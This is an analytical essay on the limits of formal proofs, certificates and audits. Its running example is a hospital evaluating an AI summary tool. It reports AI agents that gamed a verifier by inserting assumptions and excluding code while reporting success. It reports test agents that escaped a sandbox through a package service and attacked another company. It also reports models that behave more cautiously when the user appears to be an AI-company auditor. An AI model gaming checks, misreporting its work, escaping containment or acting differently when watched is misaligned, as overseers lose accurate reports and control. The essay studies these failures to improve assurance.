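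The first repairs were supported by informal arguments, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around the repairs. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. The model includes repeated messages, reinstalled keys and a power-saving mode that had seemed irrelevant to security. It reproduces the attacks when no repairs are applied, and the paper proves that the keys stay secret once certain repairs are made. The proof covers the design of the protocol, so a router whose software departs from it could still be vulnerable.

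### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Proofs about working software have similar gaps. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each lets several servers keep copies of the same data and came with a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

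| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network returns a whole request, and crashed when it got only part of one |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make IronFleet's tool accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out a request twice |
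| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The last row is impressive because the researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for faults in the protocols, which are hard to get right. They found many known protocol bugs in mature systems without proofs. Three prototypes are a small sample, and an unsuccessful search can't show that no bugs remain, but the contrast is good evidence that the proofs worked.

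The bugs were mostly in the few hundred lines where proved code met everything else, so developers know where to concentrate their tests. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools for those parts, and the tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. For the hospital's gate, this would mean testing the code that passes requests to the database.

### Certificates for image classifiers

Some image classifiers issue a certificate with each label. For a classifier *f*, an image *x* and a chosen distance ε, the certificate establishes that

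*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ ε

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ measures how much the pixels have changed. The correct label appears nowhere in this formula. A classifier that labelled every picture "hook" would deserve a certificate for all of them.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploited this in *Breaking certified defenses* with an attack that makes smooth changes of shade and colour across a whole image. The changes are larger than ε but hard for people to notice. They move the image so far into the region of a wrong label that small further changes don't alter the label, and the classifier certifies it. One classifier labelled an altered picture of a black swan "hook" and issued a strong certificate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, the altered images received larger certified distances on average than the originals. On the more detailed ImageNet pictures,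 this was true at only one of three settings.

Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificates remained technically correct. The specification covers only changes that are small by one measure, while a user wants the right label despite any change that a person would overlook. Certificates can also help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that used them to find smaller harmful changes than comparable attacks did.

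A certificate can also be false. Verifiers usually model exact arithmetic, but computers round after each calculation, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, adjusted the brightness of an image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust. They then searched for tiny changes, within the permitted distance, that would make the real network assign a different label because of rounding error. They found such changes for several common ways of running the same network.

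In this case the model did not match the deployed system. Jia and Rinard conclude that ad hoc patches will not fix the problem, and that verifiers must allow for rounding in both the network and their own calculations. Failures so close to the boundary may rarely happen by accident, but an attacker can search for them.

### Correct proofs of AI-written code

AI agents now write both programs and proofs, so more buyers are likely to receive verified software. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that when developers accept AI-written code with little or no review, formal specifications become the only scalable way to check that it does what they wanted. That check depends heavily on the specification, which an AI may also have written.

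A proof establishes that a program satisfies its specification. That is enough for the user if the specification rules out every program they would reject. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a specification that allows too much. A user asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

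Amster and colleagues assembled 182 examples in which the formal specification disagrees with the written requirement, and the verifier accepted them all. The examples are deliberate, so they show that a verifier cannot detect this kind of error, but not how often it occurs. To detect it, the researchers had one language model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement, and another compare the translation with the requirement. On this type of program, the method caught 94.5 per cent of the mismatches and accepted 91.7 per cent of the faithful specifications. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that a specification is faithful by about 17 (0.917/0.055). This check is useful, but it has an error rate, and the committee would again be relying on such a check however certain the proof is.

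Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports on a real project. AI agents wrote nearly all of a collection of security software, and a verifier proved all 49,280 of the statements it generated about the code. For most of the collection, these statements ruled out run-time errors such as overflows and did not cover whether the program computed the right thing. Two faults survived:

- An encryption routine called FrodoKEM encoded two bits at a time, which is right for its smallest setting and wrong for the larger ones. It passed every proof, and its tests at the smallest setting. Standard test cases for the larger settings exposed the fault.
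- A program for secure remote login (SSH) combined two values in the wrong order when it computed its keys. Every proof succeeded, and so did the initial connection to an independent program, OpenSSH. The first encrypted packet then failed.

The agents also found ways around the proofs. When one could not prove some statements, it inserted an instruction for the verifier to assume them, and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, agents excluded many sections of code from the proof. Philipp caught both by reviewing the work, but a buyer who saw only the verifier's final result might have missed them. A vendor that offers a proof should therefore list everything the proof assumes or leaves out.

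Philipp still makes a good case for proof. One component took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer's version. He estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving, though only from this comparison. If proofs come to take that much less human effort, a larger share of the human work will be deciding what to prove.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system does to the world, as well as about its code. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a design with three parts:

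- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

The main objection is that most of the difficulty lies in the world model and the specification. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody will obtain strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world, and that at best we may get guarantees about rough approximations of that world. The specification is no easier, since it has to define harm mathematically. Even for ordinary programs, Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definition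 of safety was correct, because "bad things" are not a well-defined concept.

A breakout in July 2026 illustrates the problem with world models. OpenAI was testing AI agents in an isolated environment whose only route to the internet was a service for fetching software packages. The agents found a way to send other requests through that service, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim point out that OpenAI had tested the environment assuming that the service only fetched packages. A proof based on the same assumption would have been valid but would not have stopped the agents from escaping.

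Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting demand, and that it can allow for uncertainty by covering a range of possibilities. Engineers work this way when they design a bridge for the heaviest plausible load without predicting each lorry. A written world model also gives critics something specific to criticize. A reviewer of OpenAI's world model, for example, could have asked whether the package service could do anything besides supply packages.

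This reply is convincing for systems with few, well-understood effects, but much less so for a general assistant, whose effects depend on what people do with its answers. The hospital's vendor could realistically prove that its gate never releases a record with the wrong number, and then test the connection to the database. To prove that the tool never harms a patient, the vendor would need a world model that includes a tired doctor with thirty seconds to check each draft.

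## Passing an audit and being safe

The last document in the hospital vendor's bundle is an audit certificate. Tests and proofs examine the summary tool, but most audits examine the company that makes it. The purchasing committee can conclude from the certificate that the tool is safe only if it assumes that companies that pass this kind of audit make tools that do not harm patients. How reasonable that assumption is depends on what the auditor looked at.

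### Documents, processes, controls and outcomes

The table lists four things an auditor can look at and what each would mean for a vendor that wants to show its tool does not omit allergies.

| Object of the audit | What the auditor checks | How an allergy could still go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The vendor has a written procedure for testing new versions | Nobody follows the procedure |
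| Management processes | Managers identify risks, put someone in charge of each and review the results | They overlook this risk, or accept too high an error rate |
| Controls in operation | Staff ran the test on last year's releases and blocked any that failed | The test does not cover allergies typed as free text |
| Outcomes | Real summaries contain the allergies in the patients' records | The failure is too rare for the sample, or starts later |

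Auditors usually check controls on a sample. If an auditor picks 25 releases at random and finds that staff tested all of them, staff could still be skipping the test about one time in ten.

A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a service company's controls. According to TechInformed, the controls can concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Security is always included, and the company chooses which of the others to add. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, typically several months to a year, so it reaches the third row of the table.

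ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, mainly concerns the second row. A certified company has a system for finding security risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. Auditors check documents and a sample of controls for evidence that the system works. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a similar standard for AI. It requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, but sets no maximum error rate. A vendor could meet the standard after deciding, through a well-run process, that one omitted allergy in 3,300 summaries is acceptable.

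None of the three requires the auditor to compare summaries with patients' records. A SOC 2 report that includes processing integrity comes closest, because it covers whether processing is complete and accurate, but the auditor still tests the vendor's controls over accuracy. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises readers of SOC 2 reports to examine the scope, the rigour of the testing and the findings. KPMG sells audits, but the advice is sound. A committee that sees only a badge on a website cannot follow it.

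### A certified quality system and unapproved silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in dozens of countries. European law required an outside body to approve them, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which assessed the company's quality system and the implants' design file. In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that PIP had been filling them with cheap silicone that no regulator had approved for implants. About 300,000 women had received them. A British review led by Bruce Keogh found in 2012 that PIP implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but it found no evidence that the filling was toxic.

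The missing premise was that PIP made its implants as its paperwork described. The design file described the approved gel, and the quality system was supposed to ensure that the factory used it. TÜV visited eight times over about ten years, always with advance notice, and neither tested the implants nor inspected the company's business records. A German patient who sued TÜV argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud.

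In her case, *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to test devices, read business records or arrive unannounced, but had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV had been negligent, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that it had. But even a careful certifier could have met its general duties without testing an implant. The EU's later rules for medical devices require an unannounced visit at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product.

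### The Nimrod safety case

PIP deceived its certifier, but a safety review can also fail without fraud, as it did with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that leaked fuel had most likely touched a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

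BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod about a year before the fire, working with a team at the Ministry of Defence. The safety case had the right purpose, which was to find whatever could destroy the aircraft, but Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE presented the work as complete when more than 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and more than 30 per cent were unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

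Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to search hard for hazards, so they concentrated on finishing the safety case. Anyone who checked only for a safety case and an independent adviser's approval would have found both. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, written by people who know the aircraft, and focused on its main risks.

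### LiteLLM's certifications and the March 2026 attack

LiteLLM is a popular program that gives developers a single interface to more than 100 AI models. In March 2026 LiteLLM's website described it as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified. On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from computers that installed it. PyPI quarantined both versions after about 40 minutes. According to a researcher whose firm said it was the first to report the problem, a bug in the malware caused a crash that led to its discovery.

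The attackers got in through a security check. LiteLLM's build process used a program called Trivy to look for vulnerabilities, and attackers had already compromised Trivy itself. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list three weaknesses that made this worse:

- Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could reach credentials meant for other steps.
- Those credentials were long-lived, and included the ones for publishing releases.
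- The build did not fix which version of Trivy to use, so it ran a compromised one.

Whether the auditors did their work properly is a separate question from what proper audits would have shown. Concluding that the certifications were worthless confuses the two.

The first question arose because of Delve, a start-up that automates the paperwork for such audits and had reportedly handled LiteLLM's certifications. Days before the attack, an anonymous group of former customers accused Delve of fraud. DeepDelver, in *Delve*, alleges that the company gave customers invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and that auditors approved reports without real scrutiny. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group relied on a leaked spreadsheet and alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

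Delve denies this, saying that it does not issue reports, that independent auditors reach their own conclusions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve describes the allegedly invented evidence as standard templates. Delve later offered customers free repeat audits and security tests. The allegations remain unproven. Near-identical wording is weak evidence either way, because honest auditors also reuse text. It matters more whether anyone tested each company's controls.

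If LiteLLM's auditors had done everything properly, and one of its controls was to scan software for vulnerabilities, they would have found that the scans took place. But the attackers gained their access through such a scan. TechInformed points out that one SOC 2 criterion lets auditors report poor management of suppliers, so a thorough auditor might have criticised the use of whatever version of Trivy was available. However, SOC 2 does not prescribe how to choose a scanner's version, and another competent auditor could have accepted the arrangement. The attack is therefore weak evidence that the audits were improper, and even a proper audit would have done little to show that such an attack could not happen.

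### The October attack

After the March attack, LiteLLM strengthened its release process and hired a different compliance company, Vanta. On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version. As in the TanStack attack, the signature was genuine. The security company Wiz estimated that people downloaded the malicious version about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

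*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system. Staff noticed, removed the file and identified the exposed keys they needed to revoke, but they never revoked the master key. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter that system and found a token that gave owner-level access to all of the company's code.

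The company had a sensible response to exposed keys and followed most of it. An auditor who sampled this control could easily have missed the exception. If a company has to revoke 50 exposed keys in a year and forgets one, an auditor who checks 25 at random has an even chance of missing it, even though that one key is enough for an attacker.

The attacker then tried to change the release process, but the company had tightly restricted who could approve such changes. This restriction blocked the attacker until they used the owner's token to switch it off. Publishing a release normally also needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, letting any two engineers start and approve one. The attacker had stolen two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have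 removed the rule anyway with the owner's token.

LiteLLM has also completed the recertification it announced in March. Its *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* says that an independent auditor validated the new report. A Type 2 report covers a past period. If that period had ended a week before the attack, the auditor could correctly have found that every release needed the office device, and a buyer who assumed this was still true would have been wrong.

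### New York City's hiring law

Some laws do require auditors to measure outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that plays a large part in decisions about hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

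The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

The statement "This tool has passed a bias audit" establishes less than it seems to, because the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can comply by publishing a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.30, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit does not cover age or disability. It also does not measure whether the tool selects people who can do the job, and a tool that picked candidates at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample.

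In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law leaves employers to judge whether their tools fall within it, so the missing documents do not show that about 95 per cent of the employers were breaking it. An employer with no notice might use no such tool, might have decided that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply, or might be in breach. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

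The State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the city's enforcement suggests that closer inspection would find more breaches. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors had the same difficulty with scope, so these may not all be breaches. Even so, the city's single case was not good evidence that the other companies were complying.

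### What the newer AI laws require developers to show

Laws on the most advanced AI models mostly ask developers to write down how they manage severe risks and to follow what they wrote.

| Law | What the developer has to do | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | No audit required |
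| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | No annual independent audit |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Regulators can evaluate models, and a voluntary code provides for outside evaluators |

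The entries for New York and Illinois are based on two summaries, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The second describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers.

SB 53 leaves much to the developer. A large developer must describe how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, what protections it applies and whether it uses outside assessors, but the law does not set the thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident, so a developer could comply fully and still supply a model that often omits allergies.

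An audit could test either a developer's framework or whether the developer follows it. Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60 per cent on a test of dangerous biology. An auditor checking whether the developer follows the framework would confirm that it ran the test and added the safeguards when required. An auditor assessing the framework itself would ask whether 60 per cent is low enough and whether the test measures the right skills. If Illinois's auditors check only whether developers follow their frameworks, a developer with a weak framework could get a clean report every year. Audits would be easiest to pass under a vague framework, because an auditor would struggle to show that a company broke a promise to "consider" a risk.

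Seth and Sankarapu make a related criticism of SB 53. They argue that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside judgements of safety, and that SB 53 kept its claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them. They count civil penalties among the dropped measures, but SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They are right that it does not require an outsider to confirm that a model is safe. They also compared seven laws and guidelines with the access that independent evaluators usually get and found that none matched it throughout, although the comparison depended partly on their own reading of what each law assumes.

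The EU AI Act also requires systems for "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, to undergo a conformity assessment before they go on sale. For most of the uses that the Act lists, including loans and social benefits, the company that makes the system can do the assessment itself, although Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, describes it as external. Outside bodies are involved mainly in assessing some biometric systems and products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

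Even a strict assessor would struggle with some of the requirements. Article 14 requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act does not specify how accurate an interpretation must be or how to check it. A vendor could supply a coloured map of the words that supposedly influenced each answer, even if the map is a poor guide to how the model works.

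### The expectation gap

Accountants have argued for decades about a similar problem, the "expectation gap" between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors deliver. Investors often take a clean audit of a company's accounts to mean that the business is healthy and free of fraud. The auditor's opinion covers only whether the accounts are free of material misstatement, and it gives reasonable rather than absolute assurance of that. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, the public blames the auditor, even though the auditor may have followed every rule.

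*An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (Porter, 1993) divides the gap into three parts: auditors' failure to meet existing standards, standards that require less than auditors could reasonably do, and expectations that no auditor could meet. Based on a survey in New Zealand, Porter attributed about half the gap to the standards, about a third to unreasonable expectations, and the rest to poor work by auditors.

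These parts call for different remedies. If the allegations about Delve's audits are true, the remedy is to discipline the auditors. The certifier's duties in the PIP case were arguably too weak, and the EU strengthened them. A buyer who expects a SOC 2 report to rule out any theft of credentials needs to expect less. Auditors have an interest in blaming unreasonable expectations, so it is worth asking each time whether they could have done more at a reasonable cost.

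### Why easy checks are popular

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing spread through public life partly because it gives people comfort. Inspecting a hospital's care or a university's teaching directly is expensive and often inconclusive, so auditors tend to examine the organisation's own systems of control, and the organisation learns to produce the records they need. Power described two common results. The audit may become a ritual that has little to do with the real work, or the work may change to suit the audit, as when a teacher spends time documenting lessons instead of preparing them.

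Commercial incentives also favor lenient audits. A vendor needs the certificate to make a sale, and usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor with a reputation for finding problems may lose customers to a quicker one. The buyer's purchasing department often needs a document for its files, and may be unable to tell a demanding audit from a lenient one. IANS Research warns that the buyer may still carry the legal risk if the certification proves flawed.

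Seth and Sankarapu identify three pressures on governments to accept easy checks: the race to release products, competition between countries, and the convenience of existing tests. Once one law accepts a simple test as evidence, the next is likely to copy it. They present this cycle as a reason to expect the problem to persist, but do not claim to have proved that it causes the problem.

Stricter checks of AI companies are also hard to design. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to a million documents can be as useless as access to none. He thinks that auditors mainly need to talk to people and that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team.

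In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which would give them that kind of access. Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards worry that evaluators who share an office and a social life with the staff will become reluctant to criticise them. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could not remove one for being unfavourable. The company could still remove confidential or security-sensitive material, and Edwards expects disputes over what that covers.

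The model may also treat an auditor differently from other users. Researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor who logs in from a developer's office could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

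### Negligence, records and false claims

Defenders of auditing can accept most of this and still think audits are worthwhile, because an audit that doesn't prove safety can expose a company that has no procedure for testing new versions, never reads its incident reports or lets former employees keep their passwords. Such a company is more likely to make a dangerous tool, so a clean audit should raise the committee's confidence a little and a failed one should lower it considerably.

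Audits also create records. If the vendor has to log every test and approval, investigators can later find out who knew about a fault and when. Logs can also hinder attackers. Jensen and Wang believe that LiteLLM's attacker used two engineers' tokens instead of the owner's more powerful one to avoid leaving conspicuous entries in the audit logs.

A false claim is also easier to punish when it is in writing. The inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the chief executive of a data-centre company had created an entity that claimed to inspect data centres, and had written letters in its name giving the company's own centre the highest possible rating (SEC OIG, 2026). The company won a government contract worth $10.7 million. A grand jury indicted the chief executive in 2024 for fraud and a false statement, and the case led to a deferred prosecution agreement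 in January 2026. Prosecutors could test the specific statement in the letters, but the letters had also deceived the agency, which received an updated one five years after the first. SB 53 similarly forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a published framework can become evidence against the company that wrote it.

There is good experimental evidence that audits can change behaviour. Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some learned that government auditors would certainly inspect their project, while the others faced about a 4 per cent chance of inspection. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points.

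The auditor's incentives also matter. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

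Both experiments measured something physical. An AI model's hidden objectives are harder to measure, but the hospital can feasibly check for omitted allergies. It could choose and pay an auditor itself, have the auditor compare a random sample of summaries with the patients' records, and ask a nurse to repeat some of the comparisons.

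## How to state what a check establishes

If the hospital hires its own auditor to compare summaries with patients' records, and the auditor reports only that "the tool passed," the purchasing committee will be left guessing again. An exact claim lets readers see what the evidence supports and where they would need a further premise.

Salaudeen and colleagues suggest asking what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The table breaks the answers into parts, with examples from the hospital.

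| Part of the claim | Example | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | Version 4.1 of the complete product | Applying a test of the model to the whole system, or to a later version |
| Property | Includes every allergy in the coded table | Reading "lists allergies" as "safe" |
| Conditions of use | Typed English notes on general wards | Expecting the same result from dictated notes |
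| Threat model | Outsiders who can send referral letters | Assuming protection against dishonest staff |
| Method and effort | 500 letters and 300 hours of work | Treating a short search as an exhaustive one |
| Access | Testers saw the outputs but not the weights | Assuming that better-equipped attackers would fail too |
| Result with uncertainty | No omissions in 10,000 cases, so probably fewer than one in 3,300 | Reading "none seen" as "none possible" |
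| Assumptions | The test cases resemble the hospital's patients | Relying on a premise that nobody has checked |
| What the check could not detect | Omission of allergies recorded only as free text | Treating an untested fault as an absent one |
| Who checked | The vendor's own staff | Mistaking a company's account for an independent one |
| When the claim lapses | At the next change to the model or its instructions | Relying on a result about a product no longer in use |

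Vishwarupe and colleagues would also have claims about alignment state the level at which researchers collected the evidence: the model, its responses to fixed inputs, its interaction with users, or a working deployment. Signed software statements in the in-toto format have a similar label for the kind of claim. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that reports should also describe the non-technical details of an evaluation's context and design, because these affect the result.

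An expiry date is simple, but it doesn't help if the vendor changes the model next week. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which the auditor defines in advance which changes matter, for example to the model version or safety settings. Any such change flags or downgrades the certificate until someone reviews it. They suggest reviewing a company's governance once or twice a year and its releases as they happen, and monitoring fast-changing behaviour continuously. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a model change should trigger recertification. The vendor could combine the two methods by naming the changes that end a claim and adding an expiry date in case nobody notices such a change.

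### Windows 2000 and its EAL4 certificate

Exact wording helps only the people who read it. On 29 October 2002, Microsoft (2002) announced that Windows 2000 had earned a certificate under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. The certificate was for EAL4, the fourth of seven Evaluation Assurance Levels.

To understand such a rating, a reader needs to know which requirements the evaluators checked and the level, which expresses how confident they are that the product meets those requirements. The requirements often come from a standard document called a protection profile. Windows 2000, for example, met the Controlled Access Protection Profile, with some additions.

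NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999) states its limits in the overview. The profile is for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection from accidental or casual breaches of security. It is not for systems that face determined, well-funded attackers. It also assumes that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and that every other system the computer communicates with is under the same management.

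An ordinary computer on the internet does not meet that last assumption. Because of such limits, Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, bluntly advised against connecting the computer to the internet, running email on it, or installing software from anyone not fully trusted. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, he compared an EAL rating without its profile to a certificate for a program that very reliably paints the screen red when the customer needed black. He recommended writing the result as "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's abbreviated name before the level.

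Microsoft's announcement instead emphasised "real-world scenarios" and did not mention the non-hostile environment. In an interview Microsoft (2002) published the same day, a company vice president said that certified products could still have vulnerabilities, but that the certificate gave "a higher level of assurance that the product is secure". Microsoft's *Overview* for technical readers more carefully described a higher level as more confidence that the security functions work correctly. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. This did not contradict the certificate, because the profile assumed that no such outside computer would be connected.

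Shapiro also wrote, incorrectly, that EAL4 evaluators inspect essentially none of the code, while Microsoft's announcement called the laboratory's source-code testing "exhaustive". *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (Jarvis, 2004) quotes the official method, in which evaluators examine a sample of the code, repeat some of the developer's tests and look for weaknesses that an attacker of low ability could exploit. Jarvis agreed that EAL4 means little to customers who have not checked the requirements against their own needs. He advised them to read the security target, which lists what evaluators checked in a particular product.

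All of these limits were public, but customers had to open a second document to find them. A vendor can reduce the risk that customers miss the most important limit by putting it in the same sentence as the result.

### Assurance cases

Even when a claim is exact, the reader may still have to work out how it bears on the decision at hand. An assurance case sets out that reasoning by dividing a top claim into smaller claims and linking each to evidence through an explicit argument. The safety cases that Greenwell and colleagues studied are assurance cases whose top claim is that a system is safe.

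Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) is a stricter version of the method. Whenever an argument moves from one claim to another, its author has to state a side-claim that justifies the move. They call it "substitution" when the argument replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as a deployed product with a tested model. The side-claim is then the linking premise. Part of the hospital's case might look like this:

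- Claim: on our general wards, the product omits a coded allergy from fewer than one summary in 3,300.
- Supporting claim: in the vendor's test conditions, the model omits a coded allergy from fewer than one summary in 3,300.
- Side-claim: the differences between the test and our wards do not make omissions more common.
- Evidence: 10,000 test cases without an omission.
- Defeater: the product shortens long notes and may remove the page that mentions the allergy.

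A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. The author can answer this one by showing that the product never removes allergies, by changing the product, or by limiting the claim to short notes. If some doubt remains, the author records it and explains why it is acceptable.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer arguments in which the main claim must be true if the supporting claims and side-claims are true. The uncertainty is then in the premises, where a reader can look for it. They also ask authors to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, as in a likelihood ratio.

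In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that assurance cases invite confirmation bias, because engineers who have to show that a system is safe will concentrate on evidence that it is. The Nimrod safety case is an example, since the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways a system could cause harm. She also points out that most writing on safety cases offers opinions or instructions and no data on whether safety cases work.

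One reply is to make the search for problems part of the method, as Assurance 2.0 does with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. *Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015) goes further and treats confidence in a claim as the result of removing those reasons. However, people who want their own case to succeed may choose doubts that are easy to answer. The hospital could ask a ward doctor and a security specialist to write the defeaters, and have the vendor answer them.

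Another reply is that outsiders can criticise an argument only if they can read it. Google DeepMind had written down the reasoning in its safety case, which allowed reviewers to notice that "AI model" was ambiguous. These are good reasons to write assurance cases and give them to critics, but they do not supply the data Leveson found missing.

### Four levels of audit

An audit report can list its own defeaters by stating what the audit could not detect. Brundage and colleagues do this for each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are meant for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models.

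| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks of tests, with some internal information | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
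| AAL-2, moderate | Months of tests, interviews and checks of internal records | The auditors reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
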